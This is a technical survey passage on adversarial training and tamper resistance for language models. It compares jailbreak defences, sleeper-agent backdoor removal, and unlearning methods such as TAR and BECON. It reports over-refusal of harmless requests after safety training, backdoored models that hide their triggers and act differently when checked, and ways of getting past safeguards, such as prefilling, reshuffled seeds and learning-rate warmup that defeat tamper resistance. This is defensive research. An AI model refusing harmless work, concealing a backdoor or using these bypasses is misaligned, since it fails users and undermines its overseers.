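After CAPO training, none of the main text attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate of each attack could be as high as about 7%. CAT did less well, and PAIR still succeeded often against two of the CAT-trained models. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 10% on a third, Zephyr-7B, but *MixAT* reports 42.5% for the version that Xhonneux and colleagues released. PAIR results depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the attack.

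Training with CAPO using a single inner step of length $\varepsilon$ instead of ten made models about as robust and slightly less useful. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with their models, they noticed that the models often refused both harmful and harmless requests phrased like the training data ("Tell me...") but complied when the same requests began "Could you please...". More inner steps would probably not have fixed this, because a polite version of a request lies far outside the ball around the original.

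### Moving the ball to a paraphrase

MixAT keeps the embedding attack but, for half of the training batches, first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as appealing to authority. It then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request. The attack set thus becomes a collection of small balls in embedding space around many prompts. A variant called DualAT applies the two steps separately, so each batch contains either unperturbed paraphrases or perturbed original requests.

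The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. The training paraphrases came from the PAP attack. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, that the model answered.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
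| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Embedding attack only (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT did well against GCG and badly against PAIR, and training on paraphrases did the opposite. At least one attack still succeeded on most harmful requests unless training used both methods. MixAT beat DualAT by only three requests out of 40, but it also refused far fewer harmless ones. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training mix halved the remaining failures but lengthened training from about 2 hours to 16.

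Training also worked better when the attacks were updated as the model changed. When MixAT generated all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when it generated them against the current model throughout training.

Gaining robustness hurt other models' performance more than Zephyr's. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the XSTest requests before training and 40% after MixAT. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of open-ended answers, fell from 73.3 to 55.6. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 60.8 to 59.1, so a developer who tested the model only with exams would have missed most of the damage.

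### Giving hard examples more weight

The methods so far average the loss over all the attacked requests in a batch. If the model resists most attacks easily and fails badly on a few, the average can hide the failures. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which leaves the inner attack alone and changes the average. Training minimizes the worst weighted average of the losses, with a limit on how far the weights may depart from equal ones. For a batch of $B$ losses $L_i$, this becomes

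$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big),$$

where $r$ is the limit, measured as a KL divergence, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In the outer step, each example then has a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$.

Suppose a batch has four losses, 1, 1, 1 and 3. Plain averaging gives each example a quarter of the weight. WARDEN gives the example with loss 3 a weight of 29% when $\lambda+\kappa=10$ and 71% when $\lambda+\kappa=1$. If $r=0.1$, which worked best in one of the paper's tests, that example's weight can't exceed about 46%. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model or solves for the best value at every step.

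Adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6% when WARDEN solved for $\lambda$ at every step. The model still answered 95% of 40 simple harmless requests, compared with 97.5% under CAPO alone. With $\lambda$ held at 5, the attack success rate was 53.6%, higher than with CAPO alone, so the benefit depends on getting the weights right. On Zephyr-7B, adding WARDEN cut the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing more often in general.

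These averages cover direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, which exposed the largest weakness in CAT. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that putting more weight on hard examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training. WARDEN makes better use of the failures that the search finds but has no way to find others.

### Attacks on hidden activations

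*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) describes an attack deeper in the network. A hypothetical "Surgeon" may alter a model's internal state while the model processes an ordinary input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No search over inputs will find that solution, but the network must contain a switch that the solution would flip, and the Surgeon can flip it directly.

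If developers want a model never to write the word "kill", a Surgeon that can edit the last layer can always make the model write it, so training against that Surgeon teaches the model nothing. To avoid this, Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the final layers and limiting both the size of its changes and the number of activations it can change.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried a version of this in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their attack perturbed one hidden layer to raise the loss on good answers, without aiming for any particular bad answer. Sheshadri and colleagues aimed theirs at a specific harmful answer. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, succeeded 6.8% of the time after targeted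 training, 13.5% after plain refusal training and 37.5% after untargeted training. In this test, training against an inner attack that only pushed the model away from refusing left it more vulnerable than training with no inner attack, which is a clear case of an objective gap.

The benefit of attacking hidden layers as well as embeddings is less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against attacks on both and compared it with training against attacks on embeddings alone. With the hidden layers added, the success rate of PAIR fell from 3.0% to 2.5% according to their main judge, which is within the noise, and from 17.7% to 5.0% according to a second judge that counts more answers as harmful. Training used about 1/36 as much GPU time as R2D2.

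Papers also differ on how much this training reduces the model's usefulness. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, Llama-3-8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after training, and its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. *MixAT* reports that the model Sheshadri and colleagues released answered 63.6% of requests on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 98% for the original model.

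### Sampling new prompts

Hu and colleagues developed distributional adversarial training (DAT) to cover more of natural language. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that might have come before a given harmful answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts, test them on the model they want to protect and keep the 16 that work best. They then run the embedding attack on these prompts during training.

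The table gives their attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 other harmful requests. Best-of-N tries many random variations in the spelling of a request, and inpainting is the attack that uses the diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
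| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| New prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT and DAT use the same inner attack and refuse harmless requests equally often, so the drop from 88% to 36% comes from DAT's better prompts. But without the embedding attack, the new prompts gave no protection against Best-of-N and left the model as vulnerable overall as CAT did.

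Robustness depended on how effective the training prompts were. In a separate test, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. A model trained on just one effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by at most $\eta$ on average (in total variation distance), then the average worst-case loss over the generated prompts is within $2M\eta$ of the average over natural prompts. With $M=10$ and $\eta=0.05$, the two averages differ by at most 1. This guarantee covers the worst perturbation of each prompt but averages over prompts, while an attacker can pick the worst prompt.

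Their evaluation favours DAT because inpainting, by far the most successful test attack, also produced the training prompts. For the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B, Hu and colleagues reported success rates of 0% for PAIR and 18% for all attacks together, well below the 35% and 44% that Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured.

XSTest scores can't be compared across papers either, only within one. The original Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the requests according to *MixAT*, 66% according to Hu and colleagues, and 80% according to Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

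### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Training against a strong inner attack can still correct the model poorly. DAT and CAT train the model to make one fixed refusal more likely and one fixed harmful answer less likely. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that this gives the model almost no guidance on what to do once it has begun to comply.

Two models could each open with a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 but differ in the remaining case, where the first always switches to a refusal and the second always goes on to give the harmful answer. Their overall refusal rates would differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and their training losses could be identical. But an attacker who can get past the opening refusal would always get the harmful answer from the second model and never from the first. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of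 this, assuming that a model's behaviour after one opening can vary independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network, both behaviours depend on the same weights, so training on one can affect the other.

They looked for the problem in the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B. Of 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests, 99.7% were the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." Training had made this sentence much more likely and nearly every other refusal extremely unlikely. They then forced the model to begin its answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one. With eight forced tokens, it no longer recovered by refusing directly, but it usually didn't comply either. Instead, it stopped abruptly or repeated irrelevant words in a loop.

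Their remedy, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), uses the model as its own teacher:

1. Run several text attacks on the current model and keep the prompts that work.
2. Let the model (the student) answer one of these prompts.
3. If a judge finds the answer harmful, give a frozen copy of the model (the teacher) the original request without the attack. For some models, add an instruction to refuse.
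4. At every token of the student's answer, compare the probabilities that the two assign to the next token, and move the student toward the teacher.

The student therefore gets corrections in the middle of its own harmful answers, which a fixed refusal does not provide. Let $K$ be the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's complete continuations after some opening. Their probabilities of eventually refusing then differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. If the teacher recovers 95% of the time and $K=0.02$, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. If $K=2$, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The loss that ASD uses only approximates $K$.

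| Model and training | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92% | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 35% | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 3% | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 0% | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 70% | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 38% | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
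| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 0% | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

ASD-trained Qwen also kept refusing more often than the DAT version after every forced opening tested. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ASD's different outer step, because ASD also trains on GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, AutoDAN and inpainting attacks aimed at the current model. DAT never trains on PAIR, where ASD has its largest advantage. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues used fixed refusals in a similar loop on Llama-3-8B, no attack on the training requests succeeded after three rounds, but the model answered only 3.6% of XSTest. Distillation's main benefit may be preserving more of the model's usefulness at a given level of robustness.

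Even so, ASD-trained Qwen refuses more than two thirds of the harmless XSTest requests. For requests that use a word in a second, harmless sense, such as "killing" a Python process, the refusal rate rose from 8% in the original model to 20% with DAT and 68% with ASD.

### Hidden triggers

All these evaluations measure failures that some known attack can find. A backdoor is harder to deal with, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ candidates, and a nearly correct string may have no effect that could guide a search.

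Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and to behave well otherwise. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This can happen if the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, because training then stops the model from reacting to those prompts but not to the trigger itself. The model then looks safer to anyone who repeats the search.

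Attacks on activations might avoid the problem because they don't need the trigger. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. In an image classifier, perturbing activations removed backdoors triggered by a small patch much better than perturbing pixels did. In Llama-2-7B, perturbing activations removed the backdoors better than perturbing embeddings on one dataset and worse on the other. Some runs strengthened the backdoors, including runs where the perturbations were random noise, so the inner attack can't be the only cause.

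Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with a targeted attack. They took five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful help whenever a secret trigger string appeared. They fine-tuned each one to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, either alone or with LAT. Neither version of the training used the trigger. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

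| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoors largely intact and made one slightly worse. With LAT, all five became much weaker, and MMLU scores were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. This claim calls for caution because the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points (last two columns), and they didn't test Hubinger and colleagues' models.

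The experiment also favoured LAT because the developers, although they didn't know the trigger, knew roughly what the backdoor did and had a dataset of harmful answers to aim the attack at. If a model developed an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training, nobody might know what to aim for. The behaviour might also depend on a judgement spread across the network, such as whether anyone is checking the output, and a small perturbation at four layers might not trigger it. Researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, with a fixed string as the trigger, so removing them is weak evidence about behaviour that arises by itself.

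Jermyn expected the method to fail against a model that was already robustly deceptive, because its internal computations might be too obscure for the Surgeon to manipulate. He therefore wanted to use it from the start of training. A commenter on his post asked whether the training would push a model to make its computations obscure. Another commenter replied that a model could do this actively only if it knew its own activations and could control them, which would be difficult.

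That reply doesn't rule out accidental gradient masking inside the network. For example, if training doubled the size of the hidden activations, a perturbation of the same length would have only about half the relative effect, and the inner attack would fail more often even though the switch was still there. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues' tests provide evidence against this, since text attacks also became less successful. The equivalent test for a hidden trigger is to try the trigger itself, which a developer can't do without knowing it.

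## Unlearning and tamper resistance: when the attack is a fine-tuning run

An attacker who has a model's weights can undo refusal training with a few steps of fine-tuning. Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning methods remove it.

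### Facts that come back

Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the information is really gone, the weights should look no different from those the model would have had if the true year were 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ is zero, meaning the weights contain no information about the answer.

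Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. A common test fine-tunes the model on the unlearned facts and counts how many steps it takes to get them right, but the model may have relearned them from that training. Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They unlearn 785 facts, fine-tune the model on 628 of them and test it on the other 157. Apart from lucky guesses, the model can answer a test question only if the answer was still in its weights.

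They ran this attack on Llama-3-8B after three kinds of unlearning. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the facts to forget and lowers it on other text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's hidden activations when it processes hazardous text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy after the attack was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

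That ratio can overstate how much knowledge the attack restores, because random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, and guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. Measured from chance, the attack in this example still restores about 81% of the knowledge.

The likely explanation is that unlearning mainly teaches the model a general habit of withholding. Fine-tuning on some of the facts breaks that habit, and the model starts giving the other facts too. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the unlearned facts.

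They also built a harder case, in which the model hides some facts but not others of the same kind. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and trained the second half to forget some of the birthdays and keep the rest. The first half therefore still contained the forgotten birthdays. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

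The attack failed in one setting. When Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at most after the same attack. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts will overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

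A failed attack doesn't prove that the facts were removed either, since each fact could still be hidden in a different part of the network. Fine-tuning on some of the facts might then fail to recover the others.

### TAR: a fine-tuning run in the training loop

None of these unlearning methods trains against an attacker who fine-tunes. Tamirisa and colleagues added one in their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). To restrict a model's knowledge of biological weapons, they proceed as follows:

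1. Install an initial safeguard, which they call random mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with these vectors.
2. Fine-tune the current model on biology text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The six simulated attackers differ in their data and learning rate, and some of them start on harmless text and then switch.
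3. Measure a safety loss at points along this run, for example at every fourth step, using text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and update them with the gradients of those losses, plus a gradient that preserves the model's other abilities.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat 750 times. Measuring the loss along the run lets one 64-step attack also stand in for several shorter ones.

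For the update in step 4, TAR uses a straight-through gradient, which is the first-order shortcut from the quadratic fine-tuning example. It writes the attacked weights as $\theta+d(\theta)$, where $d$ is the total change made by the attacker, and treats $d$ as a constant. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, L\big(\theta+d(\theta)\big)\ \approx\ \nabla L\,\big|_{\theta+d(\theta)},$$

so the gradient at the end of the attack applies unchanged to the start.

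#### Which loss to raise

The attacker fine-tunes the model to lower its cross-entropy on hazardous text, so the obvious safety loss is the negative of that cross-entropy. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high in the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the attacker then recovered and the loss stayed low.

Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, worked better as the loss. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is $\ln 128{,}256$, or about 11.76. With this loss, the model eventually resisted the simulated attacker at every point of the 64-step run. The attacker lowers cross-entropy while the defender raises entropy, so TAR solves a bilevel problem rather than a min-max one.

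Averaging may be part of the reason. Suppose the loop measures the loss at 16 points. A cross-entropy of 200 at the first point and 2 at the other fifteen gives an average of 14.4, which is better for the defender than a steady 11.76. Entropy can't go above 11.76, so a spike at one point can't make up for low values elsewhere. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in their comparison.

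#### Twenty-six attacks

They tested the finished model with 26 fine-tuning attacks. Each attack ran for 500 steps and was repeated with three random seeds. The attacks varied the optimizer, the data, the learning rate and its schedule, and the number of examples per step. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests expert knowledge related to dangerous topics. "Other knowledge" is accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects.

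| Llama-3-8B | Other knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Random mapping alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR without random mapping | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random mapping alone hid the knowledge, but the attacks recovered most of it, so nearly all the resistance came from training against simulated attackers. TAR also did well in chemistry and cybersecurity, with averages of 27.1% and 28.6% after 24 attacks in each domain.

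The fourth row is odd because the attacks fine-tuned the model on biology, yet it knew less about biosecurity afterward. When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model generally knew little about other subjects either. So the training seems to have produced a model that breaks when someone tampers with it, rather than one that never had the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the damage acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. But the damage also affects honest users whose data happens to include some of the restricted material, though fine-tuning on economics texts worked normally.

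Averaging over attacks can also overstate robustness, since a real attacker would use the best one. If 20 of the attacks left accuracy at 28% and the other six restored it to 59%, the average would still be 35%. In the actual tests, TAR held up less consistently against LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. None of the simulated attackers in training used LoRA. Nearly all the test attacks used the same two learning rates as the simulated ones.

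#### Longer and more varied inner attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The attacker's loss started on a plateau in every case, and the plateau was higher and lasted longer when the simulated attack had been longer. The loss never fell below 7 in one 1,000-step attack on the model trained with 64 steps. The same attack on a model trained with an ordinary unlearning method needed fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where the knowledge comes back.

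This is much better than the quadratic example suggests. TAR evidently changed the shape of the attacker's loss well beyond the 64 steps it trained on.

The variety of simulated attackers in training also mattered. An early version of TAR had none that switched between harmless and hazardous text, and attacks of this kind restored accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version to the training lowered this to 29.7% in 500-step attacks. It also helped against other attacks, lowering the average accuracy over all 26 from 44.9% to 35.2%.

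TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After attackers had fine-tuned on 541 harmful conversations, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B chatbot. Before any fine-tuning, though, jailbreaks succeeded more than twice as often against the TAR model (31.4%) as against the ordinary one (14.7%).

### The same attack with another seed

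In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the TAR model that its developers had released. They used the developers' code and settings, with 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best seed for each attack reached more than 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

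The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they weren't wrong as measurements of a single run. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of five will succeed about 87% of the time.

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated the discrepancy and found a fault in their data loader, the program that orders the training examples. A standard software library had been replacing their random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks used only orderings that the simulated attacks had already used during training.

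After fixing the fault, they ran five 1,000-step attacks, each with the examples in a different order. The attacker's loss stayed on its plateau for about 500 steps in all five and varied a lot after that. The first release of their paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and the revised version claims hundreds. Still, 500 steps is about eight times the length of the simulated attacks. At 1,000 steps there is a search gap, because just reshuffling the examples reveals failures that the original tests missed.

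#### Getting past the spike

Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. They suspect the resulting updates were large enough to wreck the model. If so, an attacker only has to keep the first few updates small.

They tried this by starting with a tiny learning rate, raising it over 100 steps and then lowering it gradually. The closest of the original attacks had raised the learning rate over 30 steps and then kept it constant. With the new schedule, the spike mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered the knowledge much more consistently. Even fine-tuning on the harmless biology text that TAR had used to preserve the model's abilities brought back much of the restricted knowledge under this schedule.

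This looks like gradient masking in weight space. Training had made the usual attack fail, but an attacker could still recover the knowledge with a slightly different schedule. TAR uses a loss chosen specifically to prevent an early spike in the simulated attacks, but a spike appeared in the real ones.

The first released version of TAR had a simpler weakness. It scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and read the full answers, it scored more than 45% without any fine-tuning. Its developers traced this to biology text that had slipped into the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. The second version, which Qi and colleagues used for the attacks above, no longer had this problem, but its answers to harmless biology questions were much less fluent than the first version's. Both versions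 also did much worse than the original model on other tests. The table gives some results for the second:

| Llama-3-8B | No defence | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often wrote nonsense, including in reply to questions like "What is microbiology?". Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the loss of other abilities with MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter, so they missed most of that loss.

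RepNoise, a method by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. It did no better when re-examined. Its original tests always presented the attacker's data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates, the worst run at two of those rates produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. Deeb and Roger also overcame RepNoise by searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths.

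Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. Claims about tamper resistance could similarly specify the permitted attacks and a budget. The TAR results show that testers would still need to search the permitted attacks thoroughly.

### Flattening the harmful loss

An attacker who fine-tunes a model follows the gradient of a loss on harmful examples, so a defender can try to make that gradient small. Researchers call this immunization. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called BECON.

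The first part makes the harmful loss flat around the released weights. Its inner attack is a single step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss $L_H$ fastest:

$$\theta'=\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert},\qquad L_H(\theta)-L_H(\theta')\approx\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert.$$

If $\rho=0.1$ and the gradient has length 3, this step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.3. The outer step updates the model's weights to make that reduction smaller, giving more emphasis to the harmful examples whose loss changed most. Ordinary refusal training continues at the same time.

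The second part raises the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature of the harmful loss to the smallest. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent is unstable in the steep direction at learning rates above 0.002, so the attacker has to take small steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, the distance to the minimum in the flat direction shrinks by only 0.1% per step, and 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps.

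Earlier work on immunization relied on the condition number alone. Nguyen and colleagues object that a high $\kappa$ can slow training but does not guarantee it. In the example, if the attacker's target lies in the steep direction, a single step with the same learning rate reaches it. They prove a lower bound on how much harmful loss remains after a given number of steps. The bound is high when $\kappa$ is large and the gradients are small, which is why they combine the two parts.

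Calculating the exact condition number for a language model takes too much compute. BECON instead splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, computes the gradient for each group, and makes the longest gradient longer and the shortest one shorter. This raises a rough estimate of the largest curvature and lowers a rough estimate of the smallest.

#### A plateau is not a missing ability

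A small gradient could also mean that the model is already close to behaving harmfully, as the loss is flat at its minimum too. Nguyen and colleagues rule this out for BECON. If all curvatures lie between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, the harmful loss is above its minimum by an amount between

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\max}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}.$$

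With a gradient of length 0.1 and curvatures from 0.001 to 10, this ranges from 0.0005 to 5. The model can therefore be far from harmful behaviour even though the gradient is small. In tests before any attack, it gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time.

Flatness at one point doesn't show that the ability is gone. The lower bound subtracts a term that grows with the learning rate and with the gradients along the attacker's whole path, but BECON flattens the loss only near the start of that path. An attacker who moves beyond the flat region may find that the loss is steep there. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent on all the data at once, and neither assumption holds for real fine-tuning.

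Nguyen and colleagues tested this by attacking Llama-2-7B with LoRA for different lengths of time. A classifier checked the answers to 699 harmful requests, and the harmful score in the table is the percentage it judged unsafe. Booster, an earlier method, also trains against a one-step attack but has no condition-number part.

| Passes through the attacker's data | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
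|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

Training against a single step gave excellent protection for up to 10 passes, but by 100 passes all four defences had failed to about the same degree. Raising the learning rate also weakened protection. BECON's harmful score was 1.0 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 34.3 at five times that rate and 54.5 at a hundred times. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

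The comparison with TAR is less informative than the one with Booster, because TAR was designed mainly to restrict knowledge and here it had to protect refusals, which it had never done well. Booster did slightly better than BECON at every length except the shortest, so the higher condition number seems to have added little against this kind of attacker.

#### Three seeds

The results in the table come from one random seed. They seem to show that RepNoise was the best defence at 20 passes. Nguyen and colleagues repeated that test with two more seeds:

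| Harmful score after 20 passes | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |

RepNoise did better only with the first seed. For an attacker who can try all three, the relevant numbers are 44.35 and 27.47. The same happened at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, where RepNoise scored 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20. BECON was far more consistent across seeds. This is an advantage over RepNoise, but it also means that BECON's failures under longer attacks are unlikely to be bad luck.

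#### Slowing one optimizer

A condition number depends on both the loss and how the attacker moves through weight space. In the example with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, an attacker who uses a learning rate of 0.001 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat direction reaches the minimum in both directions in a single step, although the model and its loss haven't changed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies defences of this type, which try to control how fast an attacker's training converges. Nguyen and colleagues cite its result as establishing fundamental limits for purely spectral defences, which work only by changing such curvatures.

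In principle, small gradients don't stop an attacker either. The attackers in these experiments used AdamW, a standard optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If a defence made every gradient 1,000 times smaller, AdamW would take almost the same steps as before. BECON still resisted short AdamW attacks, so it must do more than shrink the gradients. It may leave them pointing in inconsistent directions from one batch to the next. The theory doesn't settle this because it covers only plain gradient descent.

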